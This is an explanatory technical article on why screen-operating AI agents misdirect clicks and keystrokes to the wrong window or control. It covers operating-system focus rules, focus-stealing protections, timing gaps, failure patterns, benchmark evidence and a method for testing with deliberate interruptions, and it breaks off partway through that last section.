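# When screen-based AI agents send clicks and keystrokes to the wrong application

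## How a desktop decides where clicks and keystrokes go

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by observing the interface and sending clicks, keystrokes or control commands. It is useful when a program has no suitable interface for other software, or when the visible interface itself needs testing. A misdirected input is a click or keystroke that reaches a window or control other than the one the agent meant. People make the same mistake when they type into the wrong window. The input may do nothing, or it may press a button in a dialog or send a command to a colleague as a chat message. The outcome depends on the operating system's rules, which long predate AI agents.

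### The agent's loop

The harness is the program around the model. It captures the state of the screen and passes it to the model, which reasons about the task and proposes an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The harness then carries out the action, captures the screen again and reports back. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may locate a button but fail to hit it, and that even a click in the right place may not complete the task.

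The model cannot see the desktop between captures. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model receives a series of separate tool outputs, and that the desktop can change between a capture and the action planned from it.

Most agents observe the desktop through screenshots, the accessibility tree, or both. A screenshot records only what is visible. The accessibility tree is the structured list of windows and controls that applications expose to screen readers, with a role, a name and a state for each. A blue rectangle labeled "Send" in the screenshot would appear in the tree as an entry with the role "button", the name "Send" and perhaps the state "focused". The tree has gaps because each application determines what to expose. Wang and colleagues note that custom-drawn content may have no entries, and that items in a long list may be missing until the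 application renders them.

### Two routing rules

Apple's *Handling Events in Windows* (2009) states that a key event goes to the key window (Apple's term for the active window) and a mouse event goes to the window under the pointer. Microsoft Windows follows the same pattern, as do the common Linux desktops by default.

A click goes to the topmost window at its coordinates. When windows overlap, the stacking order (Microsoft's term is "Z order") determines which one is on top. According to Microsoft's *Mouse Input Overview*, the window that receives the click need not be active or have keyboard focus. The main exception is mouse capture, in which a foreground window temporarily receives all mouse events, typically so that it can follow a drag beyond its border.

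Clicking an inactive window normally activates the window and also registers as a click inside it, but an application can control both effects for each of its windows. Microsoft documents all four combinations. In one of them, the window comes to the front but discards the click, so an agent that tried to press a button there would see the right window in front and no other effect.

A keystroke does not specify which program should receive it. On Windows, the keyboard driver and layout translate the key into a message, and the system posts that message to the program whose window has the keyboard focus at that moment. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* distinguishes the active window, which is the top-level window the user is currently working with, from the keyboard focus, which belongs to either that window or one control inside it. All typed input goes to the window or control that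 has the focus until the focus moves.

Browsers add two more layers. AI Engineer distinguishes which application the operating system selects, whether the browser selects its own toolbar or the page, and which field the page selects. Typed text reaches a web form only if all three selections are right.

Windows raises a window when it activates it, so the active window is usually also the one on top. However, Microsoft's *What’s the difference between HWND_TOP and HWND_TOPMOST?* describes "topmost" windows that always stay above ordinary ones, whether or not they are active. A window can therefore be in front of all the others and receive no keystrokes. Some Linux users also set focus to follow the pointer. One of them reported on Launchpad, a bug tracker, that a window raised with Alt+Tab promptly lost focus to the window under the mouse. With that setting, an agent's next line of text can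 go to whichever window it last left the pointer over.

The two rules can treat the same event differently. Suppose an agent is working in a terminal, a window for typed commands, on the left half of the screen. A chat program opens a reply window in the lower right corner and takes keyboard focus. If the agent next clicks a tab at the top left of the terminal, the click lands correctly because the terminal is still the topmost window at that point, and it makes the terminal active again. If the agent instead types "git push" and presses Enter, the text goes into the reply window and is sent as a chat message. If the pop-up were instead a notification that covered the terminal's tab without taking focus, the click would hit the notification, but the typed command would still reach the terminal.

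### What different pop-ups do

An overlay is anything that lies above the intended target, whether a separate window, a notification or a layer inside a web page. An interruption that covers the target can catch clicks meant for it, and one that takes keyboard focus can catch the typing, so a builder needs to know which of the two a given interruption does. A modal dialog blocks the window behind it until someone answers it, while a non-modal dialog leaves that window usable. Panes can also misdirect typing by taking focus, although they are not pop-ups.

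| Element | Takes keyboard focus? | Covers the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Modal dialog | Normally, on opening | Often in part, and it blocks the rest of the window behind it |
| Non-modal dialog or floating panel | Often on opening, sometimes only after a click | Only where it lies |
| Notification | Normally not | Yes, if the target is in that part of the screen |
| In-page overlay | Depends on the page's code | Yes, sometimes the whole page |
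| Pane within one window | After a click, a shortcut or a move by the application | No, panes lie side by side |

Modal dialogs are the most disruptive of these because they interfere with both clicks and keystrokes. On Windows, a program can disable the window behind a dialog. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input* explains that a disabled window receives neither clicks nor key presses, so clicking a visible button in it does nothing. A keystroke can also activate the wrong control. In an example from AI Engineer, an agent is about to press Space to activate a focused "Open report" button on a page when a modal dialog opens and focus moves to its Cancel button, so pressing Space activates Cancel instead. When such a dialog closes, focus generally returns to the element that opened it, but some workflows send it elsewhere, so an agent that sees the dialog close can't be sure where its next keystroke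 will go.

Non-modal windows are less predictable. According to Apple's design guidance for Mac windows, panels such as Colors and Fonts typically become the key window only when someone clicks the title bar or a component that needs the keyboard, such as a text field. An agent that types a font size into such a panel moves the focus there, and the document it was editing will not receive the next paragraph until the focus moves back.

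An in-page overlay does not appear in the operating system's list of windows. The browser is still one active window, in the same place in the stacking order. The accessibility pattern that web developers follow for modal dialogs moves keyboard focus into the dialog, but a cookie banner or an advertisement may leave the focus where it was. In that case the overlay intercepts clicks, while typing still goes into a field the agent can no longer see.

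Keystrokes can go to the wrong pane within a window, even when nothing interrupts the agent, the right window is active and nothing covers the target. Many code editors show a source file above a terminal in a single window. If the file has focus, a command meant for the terminal is typed into the source code.

### What operating systems do about focus stealing

Focus stealing occurs when a program takes keyboard focus without the user or agent asking for it. In a September 2024 post, developers of GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop, argued for preventing it because a malicious program could place a window over the current one and collect a password, and even a harmless pop-up can receive half a sentence meant for another window. But a complete ban would break ordinary behaviour, such as a browser coming forward when the user clicks a link in a chat. All the major desktops therefore allow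 some focus changes and refuse others.

On Windows, a program asks to come to the front by calling a function named SetForegroundWindow. Microsoft's *SetForegroundWindow function (winuser.h)* lists the conditions. The caller must be a traditional desktop application, no menu may be active, and the program now in the foreground must not have locked out such calls. In addition, at least one of these must hold:

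- the foreground lock time-out, a period of protection after user input, has expired;
- the caller is already the foreground process;
- the foreground process started the caller;
- there is no foreground window at present;
- the caller received the last input event;
- someone is debugging the caller or the foreground process.

Windows may refuse even then, and it flashes the program's taskbar button when it does. A foreground program can also pass its permission to another program. A program can lock these calls, but Microsoft's *LockSetForegroundWindow function (winuser.h)* states that the lock lifts when the user presses Alt or clicks a background window.

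These rules partly protect an agent. They keep an unrelated program from interrupting, at least until the time-out expires. They do little to prevent interruptions from the program the agent is using, which is in the foreground, probably received the last input, and can open a dialog at any time. A helper program launched by that program is also allowed to take the foreground.

*What's new in AppKit* (Kandrikar and Ledet, 2023) explained that macOS Sonoma changed activation from a command to a request. The active application can yield to a named successor, and the system considers that and the user's current activity before deciding whether to grant the request. If it declines, the active application stays active. Apple's page for the new call, *activate()*, also does not guarantee activation.

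Kandrikar and Ledet told developers that the system would ignore the option in the older call that forces an application in front of others. In a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *NSApp.activate() does not work with menu bar apps*, developers reported that the older call still brought their windows forward, while the new one left them behind whatever was already open. A member of Apple's developer relations staff replied that the strictness was intended. On a Mac, then, a program can still force itself to the front while an agent is working, and a window the agent asked for can open hidden beneath another.

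Linux desktops assign focus differently depending on the display system. Under the older system, X11, an application could assign the focus itself, and KDE's window manager would try to undo the change after a visible flicker, according to Neowin's *KDE Plasma prepares crackdown on focus-stealing window behavior under Wayland*. Under its successor, Wayland, "an application cannot take focus, it can only receive focus", as the KDE developer Broulik (2025) writes in *On Window Activation*. The program that has focus obtains a token tied to its window and to a recent click or key press, then passes it to the program that should receive focus next. That program presents the token to the compositor, the component that manages windows on screen. *XDG activation*, the Wayland specification for this exchange, allows the compositor to refuse the request.

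The design is stricter than the defaults have been. When GNOME developers described their system in 2024, its default "smart" mode gave most new windows focus even if they had not requested it, and applied the full test only to existing windows. A malicious program could therefore defeat the protection by opening a new window. KDE's default under Wayland was similarly permissive toward applications that misused the protocol. In 2025 its developers added an "Extreme" setting that activates a window only if it has a valid token, and OSnews reported a plan to start with forgiving settings and tighten them over time. An agent's builder who controls the machine can choose the strict setting on either desktop, but windows the agent needs, such as those launched from a terminal, may then open without focus.

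Even when the system lets a program switch windows, the switch may not finish immediately. On Windows, SetForegroundWindow does part of its work at once and part later. Microsoft's *Why does calling SetForegroundWindow immediately followed by GetForegroundWindow not return the same* (2016) warns that a program can call it successfully, then check which window is in front and get a different one. Apple's *activate(ignoringOtherApps:)* also warns of a time lag. A harness that types immediately after switching windows may therefore still be typing into the old one.

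### What a screenshot shows of focus

An agent that works from screenshots has to infer focus from small visual cues. Windows highlights the title bar and border of the active window. On a Mac, the three buttons in the corner of the key window are coloured, while those of other windows are grey. Within a window, a blinking text cursor, a highlighted field or an outline around a button shows which control has focus. Microsoft's *Win32 Activation and Focus* shows both kinds of cue in the Run dialog of an older Windows version. Pressing Tab moves a dotted rectangle to the Cancel button, and switching to another application removes the rectangle and turns the title bar from dark blue to light blue.

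People can use these cues easily, partly because they see the cues change. In a single screenshot, the cues are a few pixels of colour or a line one or two pixels wide, and shrinking the image before it reaches the model can blur them away. A blinking cursor may be invisible at the moment of capture. A small floating panel may be receiving keystrokes even when the window beneath it is the largest and most central, and so the one a viewer would assume is active.

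Visual cues to focus can also be wrong. Apple tells developers that windows built from its standard components change appearance automatically, but that developers who draw their own windows must program these changes themselves. Similarly, Kandrikar and Ledet instructed developers of custom text views to hide the text cursor when the view loses focus. If an application doesn't do this, the cursor stays visible in a field that no longer receives typing.

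The accessibility tree marks which element has focus, so an agent doesn't have to guess from pixels if the application reports focus correctly. But a web page can keep a field focused while another application receives the keystrokes. An element marked "focused" is the recipient only if its window is also active.

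## How a command ends up in the wrong application

An agent can read the screen correctly and choose a sensible action, but still send it to the wrong place because the desktop changed before the input arrived. In other cases the agent was wrong about the desktop from the start. Misdirected input arises in six main ways, and a builder needs to know which one occurred, since a fix for one may do nothing for another. The builder can find out from the log if the harness records when it captured the screen, exactly what it passed to the model, when it sent each input, and which window and control had the focus at that moment. With only screenshots and actions, the builder can tell that something went wrong but often not why.

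### The screen changes after the capture

After the capture, while the model is choosing an action, a dialog opens or another program takes keyboard focus. The harness then sends the input as planned, and whatever is now on top or in focus receives it. The chat window that received "git push" in the earlier example could have opened at this point.

The change can also come from the agent's previous action, which may still be taking effect. The blog post *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen* describes a panel that slides into view over 300 milliseconds. If the harness captures the screen midway, the agent clicks where a button was before it moved. The agent's own software can also cause the change. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reported in *Agent Window steals focus and opens file tabs while typing follow-up prompts* that the minimised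 editor kept taking focus from other applications. The interruptions coincided with agent actions that started small helper programs, apparently without the Windows setting that stops such programs from opening a window.

The observation-to-action gap is the time between capturing the screen and sending the input planned from that capture. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, using ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The tasks involved files, a terminal and a browser. Xu logged when the harness captured each screenshot and when it passed the resulting click or keystroke to the operating system. The mean gap was 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

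Ten tasks is a very small sample. If the values were independent and roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. The gap also depends on the task, the model and the form of the observation. Xu found a mean of 4.06 seconds in 45 trials on one simple checkout page. In *WindowsWorld*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the model's share of each step. Their averages ranged from 5.69 seconds for Qwen3-VL-Plus with plain screenshots to 43.69 seconds for Gemini 3 Pro with screenshots that had numbered boxes drawn over the controls. These are older models, and a current one may be faster.

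A gap of a few seconds before each action can add up to a substantial risk over a whole task. Suppose something changes the keyboard focus once every ten minutes on average, and an agent performs 60 actions with a 6.5-second gap before each. The gaps total 390 seconds, or 6.5 minutes, so the expected number of focus changes during them is 0.65. The chance of at least one is 1 - exp(-0.65), or about 48%. With 0.1-second gaps, the total would be six seconds and the chance 1 - exp(-0.01), or about 1%. The shortest and longest gaps that Xu recorded would give 27% and 73%.

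The rate of one event every ten minutes is invented. The formula also assumes that focus changes occur at a constant average rate, independently of one another and of the agent, and that the gaps are equally long and do not overlap. Real dialogs often violate the independence assumption because many open just after one of the agent's own inputs, when the harness may already have made its next capture. The result is the chance of exposure, which is higher than the chance of an error because a focus change does no harm if the agent planned to click a part of the window that is still uncovered.

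The length of the gap doesn't fully explain a failure either. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, log four separate events: the interface changes, a new observation reaches the agent, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the input. From the order of these events they distinguish four failures:

- Missed: the relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
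- Stale: a newer observation is available before the decision becomes final, but the agent uses an older one.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the decision becomes final and wrong by the time the input arrives.
- Late: the input arrives after the opportunity has closed.

In two of their runs, an agent tried to click a notification before it disappeared, but both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification vanished after the decision was final, so the remedy was to deliver the click faster. In the other, it vanished before the decision was final, so a more recent capture could have changed the decision. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an everyday example from one of the 14 users interviewed, who described an agent that took about five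 seconds to respond and kept missing buttons that appeared for only a few seconds.

Chen and Wang also tested one agent under two conditions, giving it the same observations on the same schedule in both. It succeeded 96% of the time when a correct response stayed valid until the agent acted, and 29% when the interface kept changing in the meantime. They built their tasks around deadlines, moving targets and expiring values, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary office work.

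In the log, the first capture shows a clear target, the agent's reasoning and input both fit that capture, and the next capture shows a new window. The deciding evidence is that this window opened after the first capture and before the harness sent the input. Neither capture will show a pop-up that opened and closed within that gap, so the builder needs a separate record of focus changes from the operating system to detect it.

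### A dialog is open but the agent does not register it

In this case the dialog is already open when the harness captures the screen. The model overlooks the dialog, fails to recognise that it blocks the window behind it, or never receives it because the harness removed it from the observation. The agent then clicks a control behind the dialog, and nothing happens. It tries again, perhaps by another method, and the input goes to whatever has focus.

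*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to answer a privacy consent dialog before it could use a flight-booking page. When given screenshots, the agent recognised the dialog but clicked at the wrong coordinates until it ran out of steps. When it was given the accessibility tree as a flat list, the dialog's controls appeared alongside those of the page behind it, and the agent tried to use the page. The paper's method separates the two groups of controls.

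They also recorded what happened with LineRetriever, a method that shortens the accessibility tree by having a small language model select the lines that seem relevant to the task. The trace went as follows:

1. The selected lines left the agent unaware of the consent dialog.
2. The agent decided to change the departure airport and clicked the link for Tokyo-Haneda, at coordinates (402, 229).
3. The dialog was blocking the page, so the agent's clicks produced no visible change.
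4. The agent gave up on the mouse and tried to reach the field with the keyboard.
5. The keystrokes moved the focus to the browser's address bar instead, and the page reloaded.
6. The reload closed the dialog.

By luck, the reload removed the dialog blocking the agent, but on a half-completed form it could have erased everything the agent had entered. The error is also hard to diagnose afterwards. The final screenshot shows a page without a dialog, which looks like progress. Because the address bar belongs to the browser, a log that recorded only the active window would show the right application throughout.

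Switching from the mouse to the keyboard turned a harmless failure into a misdirected input. When a control doesn't respond, an agent takes a larger risk by pressing Tab or a shortcut than by clicking again, because the keystroke may take effect somewhere else.

Even a complete screenshot in the log does not prove that the model received it. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harness that captures the screen after every step but sends the model a screenshot only when the model requests one. A developer who sees a dialog in such a log may blame the model for ignoring it, although the model never received the image. To find the cause, the developer should check the observation that the harness sent to the model. If the dialog is in the saved capture but missing from that observation, the harness or its settings caused the failure.

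The most common sign is that the agent clicks the same control several times with hardly any difference between screenshots. *PrecogUI* (2026) lists a nearly unchanged layout as a sign of an ineffective action. Its signs of a blocking dialog are a panel across the main content, a dimmed background and buttons such as "Close" or "Not now". When both sets of signs are present and the agent's reasoning never mentions a dialog, the agent has probably not noticed it. One user who spoke to Zhang and colleagues described agents as "inexplicably stuck in pop-up windows".

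### The agent assumes that a switch of application succeeded

To switch between applications, an agent presses Alt+Tab, clicks an icon or runs a command. The operating system may refuse the request, complete it late or bring forward a different window. If the agent continues without checking, its next keystrokes go to the previous application or to that different window.

Li and colleagues recorded an agent pasting data into the wrong application in WindowsWorld, a benchmark of office tasks on Windows virtual machines. Most of the tasks involve several applications, and the best agent completed about a fifth of them all. In this case, the agent had to move data from an Excel spreadsheet into a Word document. With the data ready to paste, it tried to switch to Word but ran into an obstacle. It pasted anyway, and because Excel was still receiving its input, the data went back into the spreadsheet.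 Li and colleagues attribute the error to unstable management of window focus, since the model did not confirm which window was active before it used the clipboard.

Copying and pasting is especially vulnerable to this mistake because the paste command is the same in both programs. The command was valid in Excel, so it would not have triggered an error. Pasting into a spreadsheet also replaces the contents of the cells it covers, so the mistake can damage the source data as well as leave the document empty. This single example doesn't show how often agents make the mistake.

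An agent can also switch to the wrong application. A user told Zhang and colleagues that an agent repeatedly opened Feishu, a workplace messaging program, when asked to open the similar-looking Edge browser. If the agent had then typed a search query, the text would have gone to Feishu.

The same assumption causes errors inside a single window. *ComputerSD* (2026) contains an annotated trace in which an agent had to change how often an office program saves recovery information. The agent clicked the box that showed "10" minutes, pressed Ctrl+A to select the number and typed "3". But the box was greyed out, apparently because the checkbox that enables it was off, and the click had not moved the focus there. The keystrokes went to a list of categories on the left of the dialog, and the box still showed "10" when the agent clicked OK.

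An agent can mistakenly conclude that it has switched applications, because the signs it relies on can look right while another window has the focus. *EchoPath* (2026) instructs the model that checks each step not to infer success from an indicator in the Dock (the Mac's bar of application icons), a running application, the state of the menu bar or assumed keyboard focus.

The assumption can also affect what the agent looks at. In a shopping task that Zhou and colleagues ran on a Mac, Qwen3.8-Max was working with an Amazon page in a browser and asked for a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed a login page for Taobao, another shopping site, because that page was in front. The model brought the Amazon page forward and took another screenshot, so the mistake did little harm. GPT-6 Astra avoided the problem by requesting an image of its selected page.

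When a switch fails, the log shows a command to change application, then typing or pasting with no screenshot in between, then a screenshot in which the old application is still in front and contains something new. If the harness records the active window, it lists the same window before and after the command.

Garbled text is weaker evidence that keystrokes went to the wrong application. Li and colleagues found that on Windows, the Chinese input method, which turns typed Latin letters into Chinese characters, can intercept simulated keystrokes, corrupt the text and trigger unintended shortcuts. This can happen even when the agent has the right window, so a builder should check the keyboard settings before concluding that the wrong window had focus.

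### The agent does not return after a pop-up closes

An agent can handle an interruption correctly and make a mistake immediately afterwards. For example, it notices a dialog, chooses the right button and sees the dialog close. It then continues with the next keystroke in its plan, even though the focus has not returned to the field it was using.

Suppose an agent is filling in a column of a spreadsheet when an update reminder appears. The agent clicks "Later". The reminder closes, but the updater's main window, which had been hidden, becomes active. The agent types the next figure and presses Enter, and the updater receives both.

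Experiments by Takeshita and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the steps after a dialog are difficult. In one version of their system, the only improvement to the observation was separating dialogs from the background. The agent handled the dialogs successfully but often failed in the steps that followed. Its overall success rate was 13.4%, compared with 15.6% for an agent given the ordinary flattened tree. Lost focus could explain some of these failures, but so could poor planning or a badly aimed click, and the overall rates can't distinguish between these causes.

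The dialog is present in one capture and gone from the next, and the first input after that is a keystroke, with no click or other attempt to reselect the original field. The expected text is missing from that field. Unlike a failed switch of application, this pattern includes no command to switch, because the agent never recognised that it needed one. If the harness records the focused control, its records can be used to check whether focus moved, by comparing the control focused before the dialog opened with the one focused after it closed.

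### Several inputs follow from one capture

Many harnesses save time by letting the model plan several actions in one response, then carrying them out in order without calling the model again. If the first action opens an unexpected dialog, the remaining actions go to the dialog.

Zhou and colleagues explain that with such a batch, the model has to decide every click before it sees the result of the first one. Their instructions to agents include an example login script that clicks the username field, types a name, presses Tab, types a password and presses Enter. If the click opened a search panel that took the focus, the name would go into the search box. Depending on what Tab selected next, the password could go into another visible field, and Enter might submit it.

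The capture is also older by the time the later inputs in a batch are sent. In the harness that Zhou and colleagues describe, the software that simulates the mouse and keyboard pauses for half a second after each call. If the first input followed its capture by 6.5 seconds, the fifth would follow it by at least 8.5 seconds. A bigger problem than the extra delay is that each input can change the screen on which the next depends.

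This problem is becoming more relevant as agents do more work per model call. OpenAI now recommends that models write and run short programs to operate a computer, according to Zhou and colleagues. When this approach was combined with several other changes, GPT-6 Astra's average number of model calls per task fell from 102.1 to 33.5, and its scores rose. A program can be safer than a fixed list of actions because it can test whether a dialog is open before it continues, but only if the model writes that test. A program that works only from screen pixels also can't easily determine whether a button is enabled or what a field contains.

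When a dialog takes focus partway through a series of inputs, the log contains a single model response followed by several inputs, often less than a second apart. The inputs have the right effects up to a certain point and the wrong effects after it. The dialog may not appear in the screen captures taken before and after the series. If the last input was Enter, it may have activated a button in the dialog and closed it before the harness captured the screen again. A builder who suspects this failure needs captures or focus records from between the inputs.

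### A person uses the same machine

A person who shares a desktop with an agent can change the focus at any moment. If the agent is about to type figures into a spreadsheet and the person clicks an email draft, the figures go into the email. The protections against focus stealing described earlier do not help, because the operating system lets users change windows. If both type at once with ordinary keyboard input, their text gets mixed together in the same field.

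People have good reason to intervene. *UFO2* (2025) notes that agents often take over the mouse and keyboard for long periods, making the desktop effectively unusable for anyone else. One user told Zhang and colleagues that they had lost patience for this reason, even with an agent that worked efficiently. Another said an agent had accidentally stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage.

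An agent can also cause a person's keystrokes to go to the wrong application. כהן, in *I had a focus guard. macOS Tahoe walked through it three times*, describes a tool that lets an agent operate the Safari browser on a person's Mac. While the person was typing a message in Slack, Safari jumped to the front and three of their keystrokes landed in its address bar.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent on a shared machine must allow for the person's activity and not attribute every change to its own actions. An agent that does so can recover. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests agents against ordinary disturbances, including accidental touches and windows minimised mid-task. In one example, the agent noticed that its window had disappeared and clicked it back into view before continuing. In another, it returned to a file it had failed to create after an accidental touch.

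When a person or a pop-up interferes, the log contains a focus change or pointer movement that matches none of the harness's inputs. If the pointer is not where the harness left it, a person has probably moved it, because a pop-up normally takes the focus without moving the pointer. People who switch windows with a keyboard shortcut don't move the pointer either, so the harness also needs to record the time of each focus change and the name of the window that gained focus. It doesn't need to record what the person typed.

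## How often it happens and how to test for it

There is no reliable estimate of how often agents send input to the wrong application. Benchmarks usually check whether an agent finished a task, not which window received each click or keystroke. Two studies from 2026 contain relevant figures, but both measure something broader than lost focus. A developer who needs a rate for a particular agent has to measure it by deliberately interrupting the agent and recording where its input goes.

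### What the published figures can support

WindowsWorld, the benchmark in which an agent pasted Excel data back into Excel, can be used to compare work in one application with work in several. It has 181 tasks in 17 applications, and 77.9% of them need at least two applications. Li and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, to judge whether each task ended in the right state.

Tasks that span several applications are usually longer, which gives an agent more chances to fail. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared single-application and multi-application tasks that required a similar minimum number of actions (10.92 and 11.26 on average). The success rate was 46.15% for single-application tasks and 14.29% for multi-application tasks. The average share of intermediate goals reached was also lower for multi-application tasks, at 35.14% compared with 65.74%. Li and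 colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from switching context and keeping track of several applications, rather than from the number of steps.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. Li and colleagues don't say which model produced these results or how many tasks they compared. If the agent tried each task once and either passed or failed, the smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 6 of 13 tasks and 1 of 7. With groups that small, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if both kinds of task were equally hard.

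Multi-application tasks also differ in ways unrelated to focus, since the agent has to find more files, work with a second interface and carry information between the two applications. Some failures probably happened before a switch between applications could have caused them. Working from screenshots alone, agents failed at the first intermediate goal in 23% to 39% of their attempts at multi-application tasks, depending on the agent. In two of the published examples, that goal is to open an image or some web pages. Lost focus may explain part of the drop, but Li and colleagues give one example of it and do not count how often it happened.

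*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) counts agent failures by type. Eight blind people who rely on screen readers used an agent running on GPT-5 on their own Windows computers for three weeks, issuing 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The researchers then repeated every command in a freshly opened application with four other models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 52.5%, and Qwen3-VL the lowest, at 37.9%.

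Annotators examined the 3,489 unsuccessful attempts and marked every type of failure that applied. Two of their categories could include misdirected input:

- "Contextual state tracking" covers agents that lost track of what they had been working in, including after a pop-up or a secondary window. It applied to 304 attempts, or 8.7% of the failures. For GPT-5 alone, the figure was 61 of 597.
- "Cross-application coordination" covers commands that span several applications, such as copying a chart from Excel into Word. Agents often copied the chart but did not switch to Word, or pasted it in the wrong place. This category applied to 209 attempts, or 6.0%, and to 44 of GPT-5's 597.

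An attempt could belong to both categories, so the number that belonged to at least one is between 304 and 513. That is 8.7% to 14.7% of the failures and 4.8% to 8.2% of all 6,290 attempts.

Even that range does not measure how often focus was lost. In the study's main example of poor state tracking, the agent stayed in the right application, Excel, but created a new sheet and then could not work out which sheet had been active before. The annotators may also have put some misdirected clicks in a different category, such as actions that did not match the interface. The agent acted through Microsoft UI Automation, a Windows system that can operate a named control directly, so the results may not apply to agents that send ordinary keystrokes.

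The participants' choices also affected the figures. Some avoided sensitive work such as banking, and some stopped requesting a type of task after it failed repeatedly. The study therefore provides little evidence about the tasks where a misdirected input might do the most harm.

### How newer agents score

Both studies used models that are now old. In WindowsWorld, Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 20.44% of tasks when given screenshots and the accessibility tree. With the same inputs, Gemini 3 Pro completed 14.77%, Qwen3-VL-Plus 4.97%, GPT-5.2 1.12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.55%. An agent that fails almost every task provides little evidence about switching between applications, because it may fail before it needs to switch.

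Newer agents do much better on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Yu, Zhang, Chia and colleagues (2026) reached 93.5% by running Claude Opus 5 in openJiuwen, a harness developed at Huawei. People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested many models on smaller sets of tasks they selected to represent the full benchmarks. OSWorld 2.0, which has longer workflows, is still difficult.

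| Benchmark | Agent or model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, all tasks | Claude Opus 5 in openJiuwen | 93.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| OSWorld-Verified, best leaderboard entry they compared | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| OSWorld, 50 selected tasks | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.6% each | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0, 52 selected tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 76.9%, with partial credit | Aggarwal and colleagues |
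| OSWorld 2.0, all tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.37%, with partial credit | Wang and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0, all tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 35.19% of tasks fully completed | Wang and colleagues |

These agents still score lower on tasks that span several applications than they do overall, but the gap is smaller than in WindowsWorld. The openJiuwen agent scored 89.5% on OSWorld-Verified's 93 multi-application tasks, four points below its overall score. Anthropic's agent, also running Claude Opus 5, scored 76.8% on those tasks and 83.4% overall. The comparison doesn't adjust for task length, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from switching between applications.

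### Why a quiet virtual machine understates the problem

A benchmark normally runs on a virtual machine that contains only what the task needs. No chat messages arrive, nobody else moves the mouse, and every task starts from the same state. This makes results repeatable, but it removes most of the events that take focus away from an agent. The earlier calculation gave a 48% chance of a focus change during the gaps in a task, assuming one change every ten minutes. If only the agent's own actions change the focus, that chance is zero.

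The choice of tasks can further reduce the number of interruptions an agent meets during testing. Aggarwal and colleagues started with 369 OSWorld tasks and kept the 295 that did not require a live public website, because such sites change or restrict access between tests. This is sensible for comparing models, but it excludes sites where an agent is likely to meet a new cookie notice or an unexpected login page.

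Benchmarks also give dialogs time to appear. The standard OSWorld software waits two seconds after each action before it captures the screen. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that returned a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog, but the screenshot it received didn't show the dialog. The dialog was visible in the next screenshot, which the model requested 5.8 seconds later. The model's average score hardly changed in the faster version (90.4%, versus 90.8%), but its average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Shortening these waits to save time may therefore expose an agent to late dialogs that it never met in the benchmark.

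Scoring can also miss some errors. OSWorld's checkers examine the state the agent leaves behind, so an agent that types a sentence into the wrong document, deletes it and retypes it in the right one can receive full marks. An agent that first sends the sentence to a colleague by mistake can also receive full marks if the checker looks only at the document. Li and colleagues found that their screenshot-based judge sometimes accepted a failed task because another window covered the evidence.

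An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that these conditions rarely test an agent's control of focus. Their harness normally waits for the target window to become active, reports a failure if it does not, and returns a new screenshot of the window after each input. They removed all three features and ran 49 tasks in a word processor and an image editor. The agent failed two tasks it had previously completed, but neither failure was due to a missing check. The harness still raised the target window before each input, and the tasks came from single-application categories, so the agent had few opportunities to type in the wrong place.

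The blind-user study took place on people's everyday computers and used only GPT-5, which had a state-tracking failure in 4.8% of commands. The other four models, which worked in freshly opened applications, also averaged 4.8%. A busier desktop may still cause more failures, since GPT-5 was the strongest of the five models and its greater ability could have offset the effect. Kodandaram and colleagues did not record how often something interrupted the agent, so the two effects can't be separated.

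Some tests, including AgentHijack and Chen and Wang's, add disturbances. These are better than undisturbed tests for checking whether an agent copes with change. But you cannot tell from a lower success rate where the input went, since an agent can also fail by waiting too long or giving up.

### A test with deliberate interruptions

A direct test needs a record of what received each input, and the most reliable record comes from the receiving program. Aggarwal and colleagues used a controlled application that logs the mouse and keyboard events it receives, then compared the log with the intended input. To test focus, a builder can create two such programs, one for the agent to work in and one to interrupt the agent. Each should log the time, the event and the control that received it.

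Commercial applications rarely keep such a log, so the harness can instead query the operating system for which window and control have focus just before and after each keystroke, and which window is under the pointer at each click. If the two focus readings differ, it is unclear which one received the keystroke, and the builder has to look for the text in both places.

The test also needs to define the correct target independently of what the agent reports. An agent that has confused two windows may name the wrong one as its target, and the log will then show a match even though the input went to the wrong window. Short scripted tasks avoid this because the test builder knows in advance where the text belongs, such as when the instruction is to type "4,210" in cell B7 of a test spreadsheet.

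Each kind of trial should reproduce one way in which input goes astray:

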